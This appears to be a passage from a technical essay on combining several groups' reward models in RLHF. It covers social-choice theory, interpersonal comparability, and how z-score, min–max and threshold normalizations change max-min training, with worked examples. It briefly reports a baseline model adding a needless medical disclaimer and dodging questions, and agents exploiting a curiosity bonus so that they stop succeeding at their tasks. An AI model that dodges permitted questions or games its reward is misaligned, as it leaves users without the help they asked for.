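If gains are comparable and levels are not, anonymity, independence and strong Pareto lead to the sum rule. Without anonymity, the result is a weighted sum whose weights the conditions do not determine (Roberts 2006, *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*). If both levels and gains are comparable and there are at least three people, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a weak equity condition allow only leximin and rules that agree with the sum rule whenever totals differ. Deschamps and Gevers proved this theorem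 in 1978, as Blackorby and Bossert report. Generalized Gini welfare, which puts more weight on lower scores, violates separability, so the theorem does not rule it out.

Even full comparability of levels and gains limits which rules make sense. Roberts shows that if a rule judges (8, 14) to be as good as (10, 10), it must also judge (9, 12) and (6, 18) to be as good as (10, 10), because changing the shared scale and offset turns one comparison into the others. A rule that becomes more averse to inequality as the gaps grow therefore needs numbers whose scale or offset is fixed.

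The smooth minimum's ranking of options can change when every reward is multiplied by the same positive factor, but not when the same constant is added to every reward. Blackorby and Bossert show this for Kolm–Pollak orderings, which include the exponential loss described earlier, and the smooth minimum ranks options in the same order as that loss. This is why its temperature is in reward units.

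### What each remedy gives up

One way out of the dictatorship result is to claim that levels or gains are comparable. Other remedies accept that each person has a separate scale and give up one of Arrow's conditions. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) shows that several of the best-known remedies of this kind drop independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count replaces each person's numbers with ranks. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's numbers so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them up across people. Relative egalitarianism rescales in the same way and takes the minimum.

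A drawback of the Borda count is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters and four options, in which option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter then moves z from third place to last and swaps their top two options. The same seven voters prefer x to z before and after the change, but x now beats z by 52 to 51.

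Developers could change the result of a range-based rule without changing anyone's preferences, by adding a very bad option that lowers some people's worst score. Ordinary RLHF with a single reward model already has this weakness, since Halpern and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which depends on which options are compared.

Other remedies relax different conditions. The product rule allows a separate scale for each person, but it applies only when the numbers are positive and measured from a fixed zero. Zhong and colleagues use the von Neumann winner when preferences form a cycle, which gives up a consistent ranking of the responses. Another approach ranks two options only when everyone agrees on their order, which leaves most of the interesting choices undecided.

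Baccelli also argues that dropping independence is itself a way of comparing people. Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1 treats one person's best as equal to another's, although the scales don't establish this equality. Arrow similarly wrote in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons". If Baccelli is right, a developer who normalizes scores has taken a position on how to compare groups, perhaps without noticing.

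### Can anyone compare levels of well-being?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of satisfaction between people were meaningless, and many economists followed him. Arrow's original framework also excludes such comparisons. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), a lecture on the methods of economics, criticizes how economists adopted logical positivism, a movement in the philosophy of science. On one common reading of positivism, a claim that no observation could test has no meaning. Nobody can observe two people's feelings side by side, so the claim that one is happier than the other would have none.

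Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people constantly compare welfare between individuals, by imagining themselves in another person's position and with that person's tastes. He also thought that when two people behave alike in similar circumstances, it is arbitrary to assume that they feel differently. But accepting these comparisons doesn't commit anyone to favouring the worst-off. Harsanyi himself argued that social judgements should not include a concern for reducing inequalities of welfare, an argument Sen discusses at length in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

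Sen replied to the sceptics that some comparisons seem safe even if most are not. In an example that Roberts quotes, few people would doubt that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Sen developed this idea into partial comparability. We assume that people's units lie within some range, rather than being equal or unrelated, and rank two options only when every choice of units in that range gives the same ranking.

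For example, suppose one person's unit is worth between half and twice as much as the other's. A change that gives the first person 5 points and takes 2 from the second raises the total by 1 to 4 of the first person's points, so it is an improvement across the whole range. If the second person loses 3 points instead, the net effect is between −1 and 3.5, so the rule does not determine whether the change is an improvement.

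The Nero example is about gains and losses, so it supports the sum rule more directly than max-min. Max-min needs cases where it is clear who is worse off. Hardly anyone would doubt, for example, that a starving person is worse off than a healthy, well-fed one, but the comparisons a developer needs are much closer.

Roberts distinguishes comparisons that are incomprehensible from those that make sense but for which information is missing. He thinks that "A is better off than B" is easy to understand, while "A is three times as well off as B" is not. If the information is missing, estimating it is legitimate. He suggests that someone who wants to maximize total welfare but knows only people's rankings might use the Borda count, because without further evidence each step down one person's ranking is as likely to be large as each step down another's.

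How we can compare people's well-being depends on what well-being is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If it is pleasure, comparisons are hard to justify because each person experiences only their own. If it is the satisfaction of desires, we can compare how close people are to their most and least preferred options, but this seems unfair when some tastes cost more than others. Someone content with cheap food would count as equally well off as someone satisfied only by caviar. If well-being consists of resources or abilities that matter to everyone, comparisons are easier to defend. Rawls applied his principle to primary goods, such as income and basic rights, rather than to welfare.

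People who agree that comparing utility between individuals makes sense may still disagree about the comparisons. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studies how to merge several observers' conflicting comparisons. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons cover only levels and differences, the only way to merge them is to adopt one observer's and ignore the rest. If three teams at a company disagree about how badly off each user group is, the theorem suggests that averaging their views will violate one of those conditions.

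### The equivalent for reward models

In max-min training, the people are groups, the options are policies, and the numbers are average reward-model scores. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine each group's offset, and it measures each group's scores in units of that group's own choice noise. If a developer accepts that a point of log-odds is worth the same in every group, the scores share a unit but not a zero, which is enough for the sum rule but not for max-min or leximin. If the developer doesn't accept this, each group has its own scale and offset, and the scores don't support any of these rules. In either case, max-min needs a basis for comparing levels across groups that preference comparisons alone don't provide.

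Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of numbers, but max-min fails under separate offsets even for the single set of reward models a developer has, as the two-response example showed. Retraining a reward model can also change its offset without any change in the group's preferences. Roberts notes that versions of Arrow's theorem don't need hypothetical preferences if the options are varied enough.

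Training adds a condition that the classical results don't include, because a policy's score is an average over responses. Applying the same increasing transformation to all response scores can therefore change how policies rank. Suppose a reward model scores three responses at 0, 4 and 9. A policy that always gives the second averages 4, and a policy that gives the first and third equally often averages 4.5. Taking square roots turns the scores into 0, 2 and 3, and the averages into 2 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking. Max-min is therefore guaranteed to give the same result only when the response scores change by a shared scale and offset. With a KL penalty, β has to change along with the shared scale.

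Some anchoring methods make groups' scores partly comparable. Letting annotators reject every response gives each group a zero that means "just acceptable", but the groups still have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a head-count rule for this situation, which minimizes the number of people below zero. A developer could use it to choose the policy under which the fewest groups have an average score below zero, but still could not tell which of two groups below zero was worse off. Using one outside judge for every group resembles the approach that relies on goods that matter to everyone, though a group may reject the judge's standard.

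Robbins's doubts about comparing different people's feelings matter less for objectives such as helpfulness and safety, because one person can judge both qualities of the same answer. Someone still has to decide how unsafe an answer must be to count as worse than a given degree of unhelpfulness. If each group also has its own reward model for each objective, the scores must be comparable across both groups and objectives.

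Sen's idea of a range can also apply to offsets. In the two-response example with a scale of 1, the max-min policy gives response A with probability (1 + b)/2, where b is the second group's offset. If outside evidence shows that b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the developer knows roughly which policy to choose. If b could be anywhere between −1 and 1, any probability from 0 to 1 is possible.

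## Normalizing rewards by their mean, spread or range in a sample

To make scores from different reward models comparable, developers often score a sample of responses with each model and adjust that model's scores by their mean, spread or range in the sample. This removes arbitrary offsets and scales, but the outcome then depends on which responses the sample contains.

### What z-scoring removes

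A z-score is a score r minus the sample mean m, divided by the sample's standard deviation s:

z = (r − m) / s

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, prove that two reward functions have identical z-scores if they differ only by a positive affine transformation. Let r₂ = a·r₁ + b, with a above zero. The mean of r₂ is a·m₁ + b, and its standard deviation is a·s₁. Then

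(r₂ − m₂) / s₂ = (a·r₁ + b − a·m₁ − b) / (a·s₁) = (r₁ − m₁) / s₁

Both constants cancel. In the two-response example, all five combinations of scale and offset give the same z-scores.

Over four rounds of RLHF, Wolf and colleagues used this result to measure how far small reward models differed from the large one that stood in for human judgement. Their worst-case training objective, by contrast, takes the minimum of raw scores from the reward models of successive rounds. The constants of these models were less likely to agree than those in Coste and colleagues' ensemble, whose members were all trained on the same data.

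The proof covers a single offset for the whole model. A different constant for each prompt cancels only if the developer computes m and s for each prompt. Suppose responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 point, while the prompts' constants have a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation over all responses is then √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. Pooling the prompts therefore shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt to about a third of their size under per-prompt z-scores.

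### Z-scores within a rollout batch

The rollout batch is the most convenient sample because GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, but it doesn't work for a rule that compares average scores. Subtracting the batch mean makes every reward model's average zero, so rounding error or the order in which the groups are listed would determine which group the algorithm selects.

A fresh sample from the same policy doesn't help, because every model's expected z-score is still zero. If a developer estimates the mean from 16 responses and the average score from another 16, the average z-score has a standard deviation of about √(2/16) = 0.35 from sampling alone, so the lowest group would change at random from one round to the next.

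Taking the minimum for each response does keep some information. In the three-option example, the two parties score A at (1, 0), B at (1/2, 1/2) and C at (0, 1). If the batch contains each option equally often, the z-scores are (1.22, −1.22), (0, 0) and (−1.22, 1.22). B, the compromise, has the highest minimum. Adding a point to all of party 2's scores made max-min switch to A when it used raw scores, but it has no effect on the z-scores.

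However, the result depends on how often the policy already gives each response. Suppose eight responses in ten are A, one is B and one is C.

| Option | Party 1's z-score | Party 2's z-score | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| B | −1.09 | 1.09 | −1.09 |
| C | −2.65 | 2.65 | −2.65 |

Now A has the highest minimum, although it is party 2's least favourite. Party 2 gets A so often that its reward for A is close to its average, while party 1's reward for the compromise is far below its own average. Training on this minimum makes A even more common, and without a KL penalty the policy would end up always giving A. A policy that started with eight Cs in ten would instead end up always giving C. After this normalization, the "worst-off" group is the one whose reward is furthest below what the current policy usually gives it, which favours the groups that the policy already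 serves.

An error in one response's score also changes the normalized scores of the rest of its batch, because all the responses share one mean and one standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3, with z-scores of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. If the grader wrongly gives the last one 9, the third response's z-score falls from 0.39 to −0.24, although its own score was correct. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same grader score the same rollout batches twice and found that disagreements shifted the normalized scores of whole batches. The two scorings could push the policy in opposing directions. Under a per-response minimum, one such error could change which reward model gives the lowest score to several other responses.

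### Rare failures and nearly flat scores

Suppose a safety model scores 99% of a policy's responses as 1 and the other 1% as 0. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.0995. An unsafe response gets a z-score of (0 − 0.99)/0.0995 ≈ −9.95, and a safe response gets (1 − 0.99)/0.0995 ≈ 0.1.

The z-score of −9.95 depends on how rare the failure is, not on how much harm it does. A formatting slip in 1% of responses would get the same z-score as lethal medical advice at the same rate. If training halves the failure rate, the z-score of a failure drops to about −14.

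A safe response's safety z-score of 0.1 causes a different problem under a per-response minimum. It caps the minimum at 0.1, so a safe response with a helpfulness z-score of 0.2 scores the same as one with a helpfulness z-score of 2. As the policy becomes safer, this cap approaches zero, and helpfulness above the average stops counting.

Rollout batches are usually too small to produce z-scores as extreme as −9.95. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that no z-score among n values can be further from zero than (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for n = 4 and about 14 for n = 200. A z-score near −10 therefore needs about 100 responses. With 16 responses, about 85% of batches contain no failure. The safety scores in those batches are all equal, so their z-scores are all zero, given the small constant that implementations usually add to the denominator. In a batch with one failure,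 the failure gets −3.75 and each safe response gets 0.25.

Dividing by a very small spread can also inflate a signal that hardly matters. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based environment, with 10 points for success, none for failure, and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a batch failed, the success reward was constant, so most of the variation came from the bonus, and z-scoring scaled it up to the usual spread. Changing the bonus's coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1 made no clear difference. The largest normalized scores were between 7 and 9 in absolute value, and the agents ended with success rates of 0% or 1%, having learned to stay in predictable situations. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the bonus. This is a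 preprint by one independent researcher, but the algebra is the same as in the proof by Wolf and colleagues, and z-scoring cancels a scale whether the developer chose it on purpose or arbitrarily.

Under a worst-off rule, this normalization gives a nearly indifferent group as much influence as one with strong preferences. In the leximin example, the third model's scores for A and B differ by only 0.001 points. After z-scoring, its scores are identical to those of model 1 or model 2, depending on which option it scored higher, and that is mostly noise.

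*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same problem for Bradley–Terry rewards, treating each score as a true value plus noise. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise has one of 0.3, noise accounts for 90% of the variance, and z-scoring scales the noisy scores up to a standard deviation of 1. Removing the division by the standard deviation improved the quality and diversity of responses in its experiments. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that for a given amount of noise, the lower bound on the error of GRPO's estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

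*TRiMS* (2026) subtracts the mean of each rollout batch but divides by the standard deviation over all the prompts in a training step. If one response in 16 succeeds, the ordinary method gives it a normalized score of about 3.9, while the modified method gives it about 1.9 if the overall standard deviation is 0.5. This limits the inflation, but it doesn't help a rule that compares averages, because each model's average over a rollout batch is still zero.

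### Summed rewards and per-reward normalization

Developers mostly adopted z-scores for separate rewards to fix a problem with the sum rule. The standard way to use GRPO with several rewards is to add them up and normalize the total:

A = (Σᵢ rᵢ − mean of the totals) / (standard deviation of the totals)

The reward with the largest spread then dominates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that, with many samples and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the normalized total is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are therefore about 0.2 and 0.98, and training nearly ignores the first reward. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward before adding:

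A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

With K uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the total, or about 0.71 for two rewards. Multiplying any of the rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to it no longer affects how the method ranks the responses in a batch.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability at the expense of accuracy. In one example, a model based on Llama stopped using Japanese characters and scored 0.99 for readability. A language-model judge preferred the trained Llama model's translations to those of the untrained model 35.6% of the time after GRPO and 68.8% of the time after MO-GRPO. For the two other base models, the figures were 66.0% after GRPO and 76.8% after MO-GRPO for one, and 53.0% and 88.8% for the other.

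Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same per-reward formula, then normalize the sum over the whole training step so that its size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. They also point out that normalizing only the total discards information. With two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) both become (−0.71, 0.71), although in the second case one response met both goals and the other met neither. Normalizing each reward before adding turns (0, 2) into (−1.41, 1.41). *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalizing makes different trade-offs between them indistinguishable.

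On a tool-calling task, with format scored 0 or 1 and correctness scored from −3 to 3, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. On competition mathematics, where the rewards were accuracy and brevity, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for another. Liu and colleagues also found that weights couldn't always enforce priorities, because training often favoured the easiest objective whatever its weight. They therefore gave the easier reward only when the harder one passed a threshold, which requires a threshold that is meaningful in raw units.

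GDPO and MO-GRPO both solve the sum rule's problem with differing reward scales. They can safely discard each reward's mean because the sum rule doesn't depend on it, but max-min does.

### A soft minimum of z-scores

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, argue that averaging normalized scores still lets a high score hide a low one. A response with z-scores of 3 and −1 has the same average as one with 1 and 1. Their method, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, replaces the average of a response's M z-scores with a smooth minimum:

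A = −(1/k)·ln[(1/M)·Σⱼ e^(−k·zⱼ)]

This is the smooth minimum described earlier, with k = 1/τ, applied to the z-scores of one response. A larger k brings it closer to the strict minimum. At k = 1, the response with z-scores of 3 and −1 gets −0.33, and the one with 1 and 1 gets 1.

Montero and colleagues explain the formula with a Taylor expansion. Write each z-score as zⱼ = μ + δⱼ, where μ is the response's average, and take μ out of the logarithm:

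A = μ − (1/k)·ln[(1/M)·Σⱼ e^(−k·δⱼ)]

For small kδⱼ, the exponential is about 1 − kδⱼ + k²δⱼ²/2. The deviations δⱼ add up to zero, so the average inside the logarithm is about 1 + k²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the response's z-scores. Since ln(1 + y) is about y for small y,

A ≈ μ − (k/2)·σ²

When a response's scores are close together, a soft minimum behaves like the average minus a penalty for unevenness. This approximation is inaccurate when one score is far below the others, which is the case worst-off rules are meant to handle. For the z-scores 3 and −1 with k = 1, the approximation gives −1, but the soft minimum is −0.33.

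The two formulas also treat high scores differently. Suppose one response has z-scores (0, 0, 0) and another has (0, 0, 3), so the second is better on one objective and worse on none. The soft minimum with k = 1 gives 0 and 0.38, ranking the second response higher. Subtracting a direct penalty equal to the variance from the mean gives 0 and 1 − 2 = −1, ranking it lower. With this penalty, raising any z-score that is already more than 0.5 above the response's average lowers the result. Raising a z-score always raises the soft minimum, because every z-score has a positive weight in it.

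The main experiment used medical questions, each with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged, and sampled 16 responses per prompt. Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with five random seeds each, then scored them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. Each table cell gives the mean score at each run's best checkpoint, then at the end of training.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
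|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with one overall score | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| GDPO (average of z-scores) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Strict minimum of z-scores | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| Average minus variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| RVPO (soft minimum) | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

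RVPO beat GDPO in every column, mostly because it lost less of its early gains. The strict minimum beat GDPO in five of six comparisons but never beat the soft minimum. The differences at the best checkpoints are often no larger than the variation between seeds. The researchers chose k using results from the 7-billion-parameter medical runs rather than a separate development set, so the 14-billion column is the fairer test. In a second experiment, on tool calling, RVPO learned the required format faster, but its final accuracy was about the same as GDPO's.

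These z-scores are computed from the current rollout batch, so a low z-score does not necessarily mean that the policy does badly on that criterion. Suppose 90% of a batch meets an easy criterion and 10% meets a hard one. Failing the easy criterion gives a z-score of −3, and failing the hard one gives only −0.33. A response that meets both has a minimum of 0.33. Under a strict minimum, failing only the hard criterion lowers the reward by 0.67, while failing only the easy one lowers it by 3.33, five times as much. Under the plain average, either failure lowers it by 1.67. A strict minimum of batch z-scores penalizes failure most on criteria that the policy already usually meets, which may be one reason why the soft version did better.

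A strict minimum also puts more weight on a criterion when its labels are noisy. Montero and colleagues took the criterion that was consistently weakest in the 3-billion-parameter runs and flipped half of its labels at random, which made the labels uninformative. The strict minimum's weight on this criterion rose from 0.92 to 2.1 times an equal share, while RVPO's rose from 1.01 to 1.19. The researchers detected no effect on HealthBench scores, though the test covered only one corrupted criterion.

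Normalization can also cancel the weights a developer gives to criteria. The medical criteria had weights, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional, and standard RVPO multiplied the raw scores by them. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancelled the weights, so training treated an optional criterion like an essential one. Applying weights after normalization preserves them, but under a minimum, a smaller weight doesn't always give a criterion lower priority. A weight of 0.3 raises a z-score of −2 to −0.6, which makes that criterion less likely to be the lowest, but it lowers a z-score of 2 to 0.6, which makes the criterion more likely to be the lowest.

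### Running and frozen statistics

A running z-score uses a mean and standard deviation that carry over from one training step to the next. The usual update is m ← (1 − α)·m + α·(the new batch's average), with a small α such as 0.01, and a similar rule for the variance. Each group's average z-score is then not exactly zero, because the running mean lags behind the policy's current scores. If a group's average score rises steadily by g standard deviations per step, it stays about g/α standard deviations above the previous running mean. At α = 0.01, a group that gains 0.005 standard deviations per step has an average z-score of about 0.5, and one that gains 0.002 has about 0.2.

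Under running z-scores, the "worst-off" group is therefore the one improving most slowly. A badly served group would look well off if it were improving quickly, and a group whose scores had reached their ceiling would look badly off because they could not rise further. Once training settles down, every group's average returns to about zero, and noise again determines which is lowest.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, avoid this moving target by freezing the statistics. Their system trains a medical question-answering model at Alibaba on many rewards, some of them yes-or-no checks and others continuous reward-model scores. Before reinforcement learning starts, they sample a large number of responses from the starting model on a validation set and compute one mean μₖ and one standard deviation σₖ for each reward. Every later score becomes

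z = clip((r − μₖ)/σₖ, −δ, δ)

where clip cuts off values beyond the limits and δ is, for example, 5. Their stated reason is that the policy changes quickly early in training, so statistics computed during training fluctuate and destabilize the objective.

Freezing also makes max-min over averages meaningful, since a group's average z-score now measures how much it has gained since the start of training, in units of its own initial spread. In the two-response example, let p₀ be the starting model's probability of A. Ignoring clipping, the two groups' average z-scores are

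(p − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) and −(p − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀))

Any scale or offset on reward model 2 cancels in the z-scores, but the lower of the two groups' z-scores is highest when p, the probability of giving A, equals its starting value p₀. When two groups want opposite things, max-min with frozen z-scores therefore leaves the policy where it started. If the starting model gave A 10% of the time, the final policy does too, however badly that treats the group that prefers A. Max-min changes the policy only when it can make both groups better off than they were at the start. For example, suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and a new response scores 0.8 with both groups. Its z-score is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6 for each group, so max-min switches to it.

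The initial spread also matters. If the starting model's responses are all alike in what one group cares about, that group's scores will have a small standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for one group and 2 for another, and training raises both averages by 1 point. The first group gains 5 standard deviations and the second gains 0.5, so the second counts as worst-off.

Xu and colleagues add their normalized rewards rather than taking a minimum, but they give more weight to rewards below their targets. One factor in each weight is e^(α·max(0, T − s̄)), where T is the target, s̄ is the current average normalized score and α here sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 1 and T = 1, a reward averaging 0 has a factor of 2.7 and one averaging 0.5 has a factor of 1.6. This is close to the weighting in a smooth minimum, except that all rewards at or above their targets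 have the same factor, 1.

An earlier version adjusted the weights to give every reward an equal share of the total, but the weights oscillated sharply and some rewards collapsed late in training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty. Formatting improved quickly and lost weight, so the policy got worse at it, and its weight rose again. The zero point may also have contributed, because frozen z-scores average about zero at the start, and shares of a total near zero are unstable.

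### Sample min–max and clipping

Sample min–max puts each model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 by using the lowest and highest scores in the sample:

(r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Range normalization removes any offset and scale, as z-scoring does, but unlike batch z-scoring it doesn't force every model's average to be the same, so max-min over averages still works. In the two-response example, as long as each batch contains both responses, the averages are p and 1 − p, and max-min picks p = 0.5 whatever the original scale and offset. The worst-off group here is the one whose average is closest to the bottom of its own range in the sample. If every response in a batch is the same, the range is zero and the formula is undefined. With eight responses and p = 0.99, that happens in about 92% of batches.

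Sample min–max is also very sensitive to outliers. Suppose a group's reward model scores nine responses from 4 to 5 and a tenth at −15. The range is 20, so the nine normalize to between 0.95 and 1, and the group seems almost perfectly satisfied. If the tenth scores 25 instead, the range is 21 and the nine normalize to less than 0.05, so the group will probably count as worst-off. One outlier, perhaps one that the reward model scored wrongly, can therefore determine which group max-min helps.

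Min–max normalization also depends on sample size. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 responses and 5.0 for 100, so dividing by the range puts typical responses closer together when the sample is larger. Taking the minimum and maximum over every policy that training could reach removes this dependence but requires a separate optimization for each reward model.

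Clipping limits the effect of outliers but hides how bad the worst cases are. With Xu and colleagues' example limit of 5, z-scores of −8 and −30 both become −5. Clipping also shifts the averages. In the safety example, it raises the average z-score from zero to 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 5, or about 0.05. For a goal that the starting model meets 1% of the time, the signs are reversed and the average becomes about −0.05. Max-min would therefore treat the rarely met goal as worse off than the rarely failed one before any training. Unlike clipping raw scores, clipping z-scores gives the same result for any original scale and offset.

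### Equal spread and equal stakes

Frozen z-scores are the most usable option for a rule that compares groups' average scores, because batch z-scores set every group's average to zero and running z-scores measure how fast scores are improving. Min–max scaling on a fixed sample could also work if the developer checked for outliers. When the reward models represent objectives that every response should meet, a soft minimum of batch z-scores has some experimental support, although it scores each response relative to the policy's current responses.

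Dividing by the standard deviation makes one standard deviation worth the same for every group. Researchers justify this by its effect on training. Ichihara and colleagues want every reward to influence the update equally, Xu and colleagues want a stable scale, and Montero and colleagues want to correct for differences in scale and sparsity. Giving rewards equal influence on an update is different from giving groups equal stakes. Equal influence is a better argument for summing rewards than for max-min or leximin, since the theorem in *MO-GRPO* is about a sum.

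The assumption sometimes gives the right answer. In the earlier example of choice noise, two groups with equal stakes had score gaps of 0.4 and 2.0, and z-scoring on those two responses makes the gaps equal. But it would do the same if the first group's gap were 0.4 because its members hardly cared. Using frozen z-scores also assumes that the starting model serves every group equally well, because this sets each group's zero at that model's average score. A developer might be able to defend these assumptions for particular groups, but only with evidence other than the comparisons that trained the reward models.

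## Measuring each group against its own reference points

Frozen z-scores set every group's zero at the starting policy's average score. A developer could also measure a group's reward relative to what it would get under its best possible policy, to both ends of its possible range, or to a level of quality that everyone understands the same way. Each choice cancels some of a reward model's arbitrary constants and reflects a different view of what makes a group badly off.

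### Four reference points in one example

A developer has a starting policy and three trained policies, A, B and C, and cannot mix them. Two groups' reward models give the four policies these average scores.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| A | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Max-min on the raw scores picks C. Group 2 has the lowest score under all four policies, so it has permanent dominance and gets its favourite. If retraining added 2.5 to group 2's scores, group 1 would have the lowest score under all four, and max-min would pick A.

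Let Vᵢ(π) be group i's average score under policy π, π₀ the starting policy, and Vᵢ* the highest average that any available policy reaches under group i's reward model. Then

gain = Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π₀)

regret = Vᵢ* − Vᵢ(π)

relative gain = (Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π₀)) / (Vᵢ* − Vᵢ(π₀))

margin = Vᵢ(π) − τᵢ

where τᵢ is a threshold for group i, set here at 1.2 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. (The starting policy is also the worst one for both groups, so measuring relative gain from the worst policy would give the same numbers.) The table shows how the worse-off group does on each measure.

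| Policy | Lowest gain | Largest regret | Lowest relative gain | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A | **0.5** | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | **0.6** | **0.1** |
| C | 0.1 | **0.4** | 0.2 | −0.1 |

None of the measures depends on the offset, provided the threshold moves with the scores, but they lead to different policies. Policy A is best by gain, C by regret, and B by both relative gain and the threshold.

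Gain and regret still depend on the scale. If we divide group 2's scores by 4, its gains under A, B and C become 0.125, 0.3 and 0.5, and its regrets become 0.375, 0.2 and 0. Both rules now pick B. Relative gain is a ratio of two score differences, so the scale cancels too, and the relative-gain rule still picks B.

Regret and gain respond to scale in opposite directions. Stretching a group's scores makes its gains look larger, which makes the group look better off, but it also makes its regrets look larger, which makes the group look worse off. In the two-response example, group 2's scores carry a scale a, and the regrets are 1 − p and a·p, where p is the probability of A. They are equal at

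p = 1 / (1 + a)

With a = 4, minimizing the largest regret gives A 20% of the time, compared with 80% for max-min on the raw scores with no offset.

### Thresholds with an agreed meaning

Of these reference points, only a threshold doesn't depend on which policies are available. It works only if passing it means the same thing for every group. With group 2's threshold at −0.7 instead of 0, the lowest margins are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.1 for C, so the rule picks A. The scale doesn't affect whether a group passes its threshold, but it does affect how far the group falls short.

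Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, build a threshold into the reward itself. They borrow from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions in economics under which an extra unit of a good is worth an enormous amount to someone who has almost none and very little to someone who has plenty. In the version they settled on, a score r becomes

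ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and k·(r − τ) if it is not

Scores above the threshold τ bring diminishing returns, while the slope k sets the penalty for falling below it. The method then adds up the transformed rewards, so it is a sum rule that gives extra weight to low scores rather than a max-min rule.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on a helpfulness reward plus a transformed harmlessness reward, and compared it with the same model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. An AI judge called 55% of the harmlessness comparisons ties, and the transformed version won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, the transformed version won 52% of the non-tied comparisons. The baseline was weak, though. For example, when asked about hot dog toppings, it added a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. The results were also sensitive to the settings, and with k = 1 instead of 2, the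 model dodged questions so often that its win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe τ as the minimum acceptable reward, but they chose τ = 0 by a grid search over a few values, and a score of zero from a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't mark the minimum acceptable response. With τ = 0, two responses with harmlessness scores of −1 and 1 become −2 and 0.69, a gap of 2.69. If the reward model had scored every response 2 points higher, the same responses would score 1 and 3 and become 0.69 and 1.39, a gap of 0.69. The transformation would then shrink the difference between a harmful response and a harmless one, though it is meant to widen it. The researchers list better ways to choose τ as future work. Labels on individual responses, or a "neither is acceptable" option for annotators, could supply a meaningful threshold.

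### A group that can never score well

Maximizing the worst-case score and minimizing the worst-case regret lead to the most different policies when no policy can please one group. Suppose two groups strongly prefer response B, scoring it 1 and A 0, while a third group's reward model scores A at −5 and B at −5.001. On raw scores, the third group determines the max-min choice, as the nearly flat reward model did in the leximin example, and the policy always gives A. If the policy gives A with probability p, the first two groups have a regret of p and the third has 0.001 × (1 − p), so under minimax regret the policy gives A about 0.1% of the time. Relative gain divides by each group's own range, so the third group's tiny preference counts as much as the others' and the policy gives A half the time.

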